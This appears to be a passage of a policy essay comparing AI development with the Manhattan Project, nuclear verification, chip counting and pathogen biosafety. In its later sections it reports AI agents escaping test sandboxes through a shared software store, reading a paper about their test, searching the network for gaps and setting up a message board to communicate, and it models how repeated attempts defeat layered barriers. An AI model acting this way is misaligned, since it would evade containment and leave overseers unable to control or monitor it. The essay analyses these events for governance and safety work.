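Martin and Halina also stress that the Manhattan Project had a clear endpoint. After the Trinity test, everyone involved knew that they had succeeded. Researchers do not agree on how they would recognise AGI, just as researchers who study animal behaviour do not agree on a test for general intelligence in animals. Success at a single task, such as chess, is easy to recognise, but if AI development is treated as a series of such tasks, it has no single project comparable to the bomb.

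AI development has no clear end point, which makes it hard to know when to tighten precautions. The Army knew the date of its test, so it could send out monitoring teams and prepare an evacuation. An AI model might become dangerous halfway through training, or months afterwards when somebody connects it to a new tool.

### One government and many companies

A commentary in Mint calls the Manhattan Project and AI development "polar opposites" because the US government started and oversaw the bomb project and understood its science. To find out what an unreleased AI model can do, officials generally have to ask the company that made it.

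The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that the important difference is "political economy". He describes today's dangerous technologies as "fuelled by trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". In the Arabic version of his *Financial Times* column, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, he writes that businessmen with huge conflicts of interest have replaced scientists, soldiers and officials. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their fragile monopoly.

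Tooze also repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A government that wanted to halt AI development would have to worry about investors and lenders as well as safety.

Tooze acknowledges that profit also played a part in the nuclear arms race. His column cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about 5.5 trillion dollars on it between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s prices. Much of the money went to private contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed. State projects can also be hard to stop, even without shareholders. The Manhattan Project continued after Allied investigators learned how little Germany had achieved. But the Manhattan Project had no American rival competing for its customers, whereas stopping AI development has an immediate commercial cost, as OpenAI's leaders complained after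 their September pause.

Tooze objects to historical analogies more generally because he thinks they console people. The arms race becomes a story in which governments managed the danger and the West won, and people who talk about the Manhattan Project say less about Hiroshima. People consoled in this way then underestimate how new their own situation may be. The warning is fair, but it doesn't apply to everyone who makes the comparison. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Elon Musk has said AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, and he almost certainly didn't mean to reassure anyone.

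The AI workforce is also divided among rival firms with different incentives. In the 1930s, by contrast, many of Europe's best physicists fled to the United States, and the war put most of them to work on one military goal. Martin and Halina think that many people who want an AI Manhattan Project would be aghast at seeing the country's experts taken from their jobs and shut in a remote laboratory. The division also weakens containment. When several companies hold models of similar ability, a thief can target the company with the worst security, and a company that stops a dangerous experiment cannot stop its competitors from trying it.

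Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid, which private firms built piece by piece and governments regulated later. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, and the comparison works well for how customers adopt AI. It is less helpful for understanding the risks inside an AI company, because an AI system still in development could break into another company's systems, which an unfinished power station cannot do.

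### A product that works while it is being built

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks people comparing AI with nuclear weapons have paid too little attention to command and control, safety and the idea of a Manhattan Project itself. She sees a real similarity in command, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear countries require more than one person to agree to a launch.

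Her point about the president complicates the proposal by Harris and Harris, who want something like the nuclear chain of command so that no single person can use a superintelligence unchecked. The American chain of command prevents officers from launching on their own authority, but it does not require anyone else to approve the president's decision.

Gibbons also argues that a nuclear launch kills people directly, whereas harm from AI "occurs downstream when individuals use deployed models for malicious ends at scale". She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay in which Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda write that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anyone can use and improve. The nearest precedent may be Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share nuclear technology, including reactors but not finished bombs, with countries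 that promised not to make weapons from it.

LaRoche and Panda are right about public release, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that an AI model can do harm before it.

AI companies also have a reason to run these risks that weapons laboratories did not. A stored bomb may frighten another government, but its owner has no everyday use for it, so Los Alamos lost nothing by keeping a spare plutonium core locked up. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin died as a result of experiments with such a core. A company that locks up its best model loses the work its staff could have done with it. For that work, the model has to read the company's code, run programs and sometimes reach other systems, and each of these permissions gives it another way to do damage.

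### Counting chips instead of weights

LaRoche and Panda argue in Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, the Russian translation of their essay, that nuclear material is much easier to trace and count than the ingredients of AI. A Romanian summary, Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, contrasts this material with AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt. When someone copies a model's weights, the company still has the originals, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

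The usual reply is that inspectors should count advanced chips, since training a frontier model takes thousands of them and only a few firms can make them. Hatz describes several versions of this idea. Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control AI through chips in ways they cannot through data or algorithms. Mauricio Baker, who studied arms control inspections, thinks an AI treaty could be about as easy to verify as some past nuclear treaties, if inspectors focus on hardware and someone develops the methods in time. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that member countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries that stay out.

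Chips are harder to find than uranium, however, because they give off no radiation. Inspectors can also learn less from them. Most nuclear power stations use fuel containing a few per cent of uranium-235, while a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent, so a single sample can show a great deal about a country's intentions. But the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model or to forecast the weather. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* considers the nuclear analogy a flawed basis for policy largely because AI has so many uses. A study by Hickey, one of those Hatz reviewed, suggests making permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart, a lesson from the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles.

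A limit on chips would also go out of date. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 8,000 chips for three months, and that a treaty therefore requires inspection of any site with at least that many. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, the number of chips needed after m months is

8,000 × (1/2)^(m/8)

After two years it is 1,000. A cheater also doesn't have to wait for better methods, because 2,000 chips running for a year do as much computing as 8,000 running for three months. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and track how long the chips ran as well as how many there were. Weapon designers have also learned to use less plutonium, but every plutonium bomb still needs some.

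The comparison fails most seriously once a model has been trained. Sastry and colleagues concede that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. A country that stole a bomb design still had to make the plutonium, whereas a thief with stolen weights needs only enough computers to run the model, far fewer than it took to train it.

Counting chips could therefore do more to slow the training of new models than to stop existing ones from spreading. Delay has some value, as it did with centrifuges. Records of where the chips went would also give governments some of the evidence about rivals that Belfield wants them to collect.

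Such inspections could serve two different purposes. The IAEA checks that a country is not diverting material from its civilian nuclear industry, and a counterpart for AI might check whether a data centre was training something its owner had not declared. Arms control inspections instead check whether countries are keeping an agreement with each other, such as a limit that the United States and China had both accepted. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) observes that AI researchers often move between the two purposes without noticing.

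Arms control can be verified through extremely intrusive inspections, as under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or entirely from a distance, as with the monitoring network that detects nuclear tests. A very large data centre would also be hard to hide from remote monitoring because it uses so much electricity. But while seismologists can usually tell a nuclear test from an earthquake, monitors could not tell from a data centre's electricity use what its chips were computing.

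Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to checking compliance with nuclear agreements have been political, and they expect the same for AI. They also think inspections are useful even when nobody is cheating, because governments that know little about a rival tend to plan for the worst. In the late 1950s, for example, the United States spent heavily on missiles to match Soviet missiles that did not exist.

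### What the analogy is good for

Even a perfect copy of the system for controlling nuclear weapons might not keep people safe. LaRoche and Panda argue that the system's admirers give it too much credit. According to Minval Politika, the two attribute Sweden and Switzerland's restraint to the cost of a bomb, and Argentina and Brazil's to their return to democracy. Israel destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes from the air. South Africa built six warheads before giving them up. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan got the bomb despite the system.

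LaRoche and Panda also think luck helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo, and American officials planned an invasion without knowing how many nuclear weapons were on the island.

LaRoche and Panda add that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed escapes by their models, but these were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage. They therefore treat nuclear history as a starting point rather than a ready-made plan. In a later podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), they argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

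Hatz answers that critics often overlook what people use the analogy for. It can suggest strategies, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction to AI, and it can show what to avoid. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have had an international body control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent and rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage will not look fair to that country's rivals.

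Zaidi and Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, see value in the Baruch Plan even though it failed. They argue that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, so equally bold proposals deserve consideration now. LaRoche and Panda doubt that politicians fear AI as much as their predecessors feared the bomb, and if they are right, the argument is weaker.

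Ord expects the history to offer only hints. Hatz reports his caution that nobody can rerun the past to see what else might have happened, and that complicated events rarely unfold the same way twice. Ord still uses the history to argue against those who would leave AI safety research until just before the most powerful systems arrive, on the grounds that researchers will then know what they are dealing with. He argues that even with security as good as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak, rivals would be close behind and little time would remain for safety work. This argument requires only that AI, like the bomb, is worth stealing and has builders who can explain their ideas to a spy.

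Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* defends the analogy as a way of thinking about rivalry. Oppenheimer compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Strategists often paired this image with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Rivals who play it repeatedly can still settle into cooperation, as Kluth thinks the two superpowers did in the Cold War. He doubts that AI is stable enough for that, and suggests the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

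In Chicken, by contrast, a driver who is certain the other will not swerve does better by swerving. The game describes the AI race only if both sides think a crash would be worse than losing. Kluth quotes President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins", which sounds more like the view of someone who mainly fears losing.

Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* compares the people building AI to Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who calculated that a nuclear war might kill 160 million Americans and assured his readers that most survivors could still lead happy lives. AI executives also keep building something that they admit could threaten human survival. Some of them invite nuclear comparisons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and has likened himself to Leo Szilard.

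The essay concludes that scientists have considerable influence and a matching responsibility, but the wartime record casts some doubt on the influence. Martin and Halina cite the Franck Report of 1945, in which physicists in Chicago predicted much of the arms race that followed and urged the government not to use the bomb militarily, which it did anyway. AI researchers may have more influence, since their employers compete to hire them and cannot order them to stay.

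Developers' motives also have little bearing on containment, because an agent that escapes through a badly configured filter does the same damage whatever its makers intended. Tooze sees greed in AI development, whereas the Los Alamos physicists acted out of fear of Hitler, but greed and fear may both motivate people in the same AI company.

### Pathogens for containment, the bomb for secrecy

A company planning a risky AI test has more to learn from virus laboratories than from Los Alamos. Laboratory staff assume that an escaped organism will keep spreading by itself, so they must take precautions before the experiment begins. The company can also learn from the laboratories' failures. At Pirbright, the virus probably escaped through a drain that served the laboratories, and at OpenAI, the agents escaped through a software store that served the sandboxes. In both cases, the weak point was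 a shared service outside the areas people were watching.

Experiments that alter a pathogen also resemble AI training because both may produce results that nobody expected. The American policy of July 2026 requires scientists to stop at once when that happens. A similar rule at OpenAI would have ended the June test that staff allowed to continue.

Biosafety levels would be harder to apply to AI. A laboratory chooses its level before starting work, which is fairly easy for germs that doctors have known for decades. A company training a new model must choose its precautions before it knows what the model can do, so it could easily choose too low a level.

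The Manhattan Project is generally the better comparison for secrecy. It had tens of thousands of staff, a hostile intelligence service trying to recruit them, and ideas that a physicist could take away in his head. AI companies have the same trouble protecting their research methods. But the project is a poor guide to the theft of model weights, which give the thief a finished product instead of a design. Weights are more like a vial of bacteria, because a thief who has one copy can make as many more as he likes.

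A company that borrowed from both fields would also get conflicting lessons. After an escape, outsiders need to know quickly what got out, as the people downwind of Compound 19 did in Sverdlovsk. Groves's system would have kept that information secret. Even governments that want to help each other with safety run into this problem. Jeffrey Ding, another researcher in Hatz's review, studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. He found that sharing the more complex technologies took a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

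Neither comparison prepares a company for a hazard that looks for a way out. Plutonium does not move on its own. A virus can evolve, but only through random mutations, and it cannot study the laboratory's safety measures. OpenAI's agents read a paper about the test they were taking and searched the network for gaps.

This undermines a standard calculation in safety engineering. Suppose a laboratory has three barriers, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in a million. Now suppose that an agent can try each barrier k times, with a 1 in 100 chance of success each time. Its chance of getting through all three is

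(1 − 0.99^k)^3

The chance of getting past every barrier is about 25 per cent with 100 tries at each, but only about 1 in 38,000 with three. These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent, since an agent can learn from its failures. But the example shows why it matters so much to stop an agent after its first few attempts, even if every barrier has held so far.

In the older cases, people were the only hazard that looked for ways around the controls. Klaus Fuchs and A. Q. Khan both worked out what they could take and how to get it out. Some precautions against such insiders suit AI agents too, such as limiting what each one can reach and having someone else review its work. A company can also test an agent thousands of times and read its written reasoning, which no security officer could do with Fuchs. But while the three spies at Los Alamos did not know about one another,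 OpenAI's agents set up a message board to communicate.
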